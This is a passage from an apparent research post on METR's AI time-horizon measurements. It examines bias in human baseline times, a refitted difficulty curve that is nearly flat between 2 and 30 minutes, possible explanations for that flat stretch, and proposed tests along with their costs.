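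The bias would have to be fairly large to matter more than the other changes ErnestScribbler tried. There were 6.3 doublings from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.6, and shortening the doubling time by 10% would require another 0.7 of a doubling. For that, the people who set the times for the longest tasks would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as those who set the times for tasks of around 9 minutes. Two skilled people often differ by more than that, but here the averages of the two groups would have to differ by that much.

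Witkin argues that specialists would save the most time on long tasks, which implies a bias in the opposite direction. Both biases depend on who attempted which task, so the same data could test for them.

A test would need to link each person's attempts across tasks. Suppose Ana finishes a short task in 40 minutes and Ben finishes it in 80, and only Ana does a long task, in 4 hours. If she is also twice as fast as Ben on long tasks, he would need 8 hours, and their geometric mean would be 5.7 hours instead of 4. With many people and tasks, a statistical model can estimate everyone's speed and every task's length together. One shared task is weak evidence of two people's relative speeds, and METR's baseliners attempted only about four tasks each, so the estimates would be rough. They could still show whether the long tasks went to faster people on average.

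ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this bias. METR must have some record of its baseliners' abilities, because Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis using only baseliners whose ability they were very confident in. The results held up, but limiting the analysis to strong baseliners doesn't show whether the strongest of them did the hardest tasks. METR could test this itself or release the attempts with a random code in place of each person's name.

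### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. In the simpler of their two versions, a model's chance of success is

p = σ(α − β × f(log t))

Here α is the model's ability, β is a steepness shared by all models, and f is a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level. METR's method assumes that f is a straight line. The other version also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. In both versions, f is close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

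Both versions were better than a straight line at predicting results on task families left out of the fit, on all twelve of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the curves barely changed.

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the human times are well measured, so timing error could have contributed to the flat stretch, though ordinary random error is too small to have caused it alone. The longest time in HCAST is about 1,800 times the shortest. Over that range, random error would make the curve about 4% less steep with four baselines per task and about 14% less steep with one. Even if every time were an estimate, the curve would be only 23% less steep.

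Timing error could flatten one part of the curve much more if many tasks in that part actually took people about the same time. Suppose a group of tasks all take a typical person 8 minutes. With one baseline each, 95% of their recorded times would fall between 2 and 37 minutes, and those times would be unrelated to the tasks' difficulty. With four baselines each, the range would be only 4 to 17 minutes. The flat stretch is wider than that, so this explanation requires many tasks with only one or two baselines. Kwa described METR's data as often having 0 to 2 baselines per task, so the explanation is possible, but the tasks would also have to be surprisingly similar in length.

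Time spent reading instructions, which made up much of the shorter HCAST baselines, could also explain the flatter curve, but only if it varies a lot between tasks for reasons that don't make them harder for AI. A fixed amount of reading time would steepen the curve. If every task includes 5 minutes of reading, tasks with 1 and 10 minutes of actual work have recorded times of 6 and 15 minutes. The work grows tenfold while the recorded time grows only 2.5-fold, so difficulty should rise more steeply than usual with recorded time.

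The tasks themselves are a better explanation. SWAA's longest tasks take people 30 seconds, so the flat stretch contains many of HCAST's shortest tasks. These are the first on the scale that require an agent to work through several steps with tools, and a model that can't do this reliably may fail a 3-minute task for the same reason as a 20-minute one. Kwa and colleagues examined failed attempts by two models and found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 had kept repeating actions that didn't work in 12 of 31, compared with 2 of 32 for o1. A model that overcomes this problem could start to succeed on tasks throughout the range at once.

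The flat stretch may also explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. Korenblit found that a trend with a bend in early 2024 fit slightly better than a straight one, and the leading models' horizons were within the flat stretch at that time. But growth stayed fast after the horizons passed 30 minutes, so the flat stretch can't explain all of the acceleration.

Uncertainty in human times matters less for the long-run trend than for individual models' horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities instead of their horizons and rescaled them to METR's graph, the two matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). A model's estimated ability depends on its results across all the tasks, so errors in the human times for one group of tasks affect it only slightly.

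Analysts could test the timing explanation on METR's published data by refitting the curve using only tasks with at least three successful baselines. If the flat stretch disappeared, poor timing would be the likely cause. METR could also time more people on the tasks in that stretch, which are among the cheapest in its collection. At $80 an hour, ten more successful attempts at a 15-minute task would cost about $200 in wages. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could again be unusually flat or steep for tasks longer than the current 30-hour limit. At the same hourly rate, four successful baselines of a 40-hour task would cost $12,800 in wages, not counting failed attempts.
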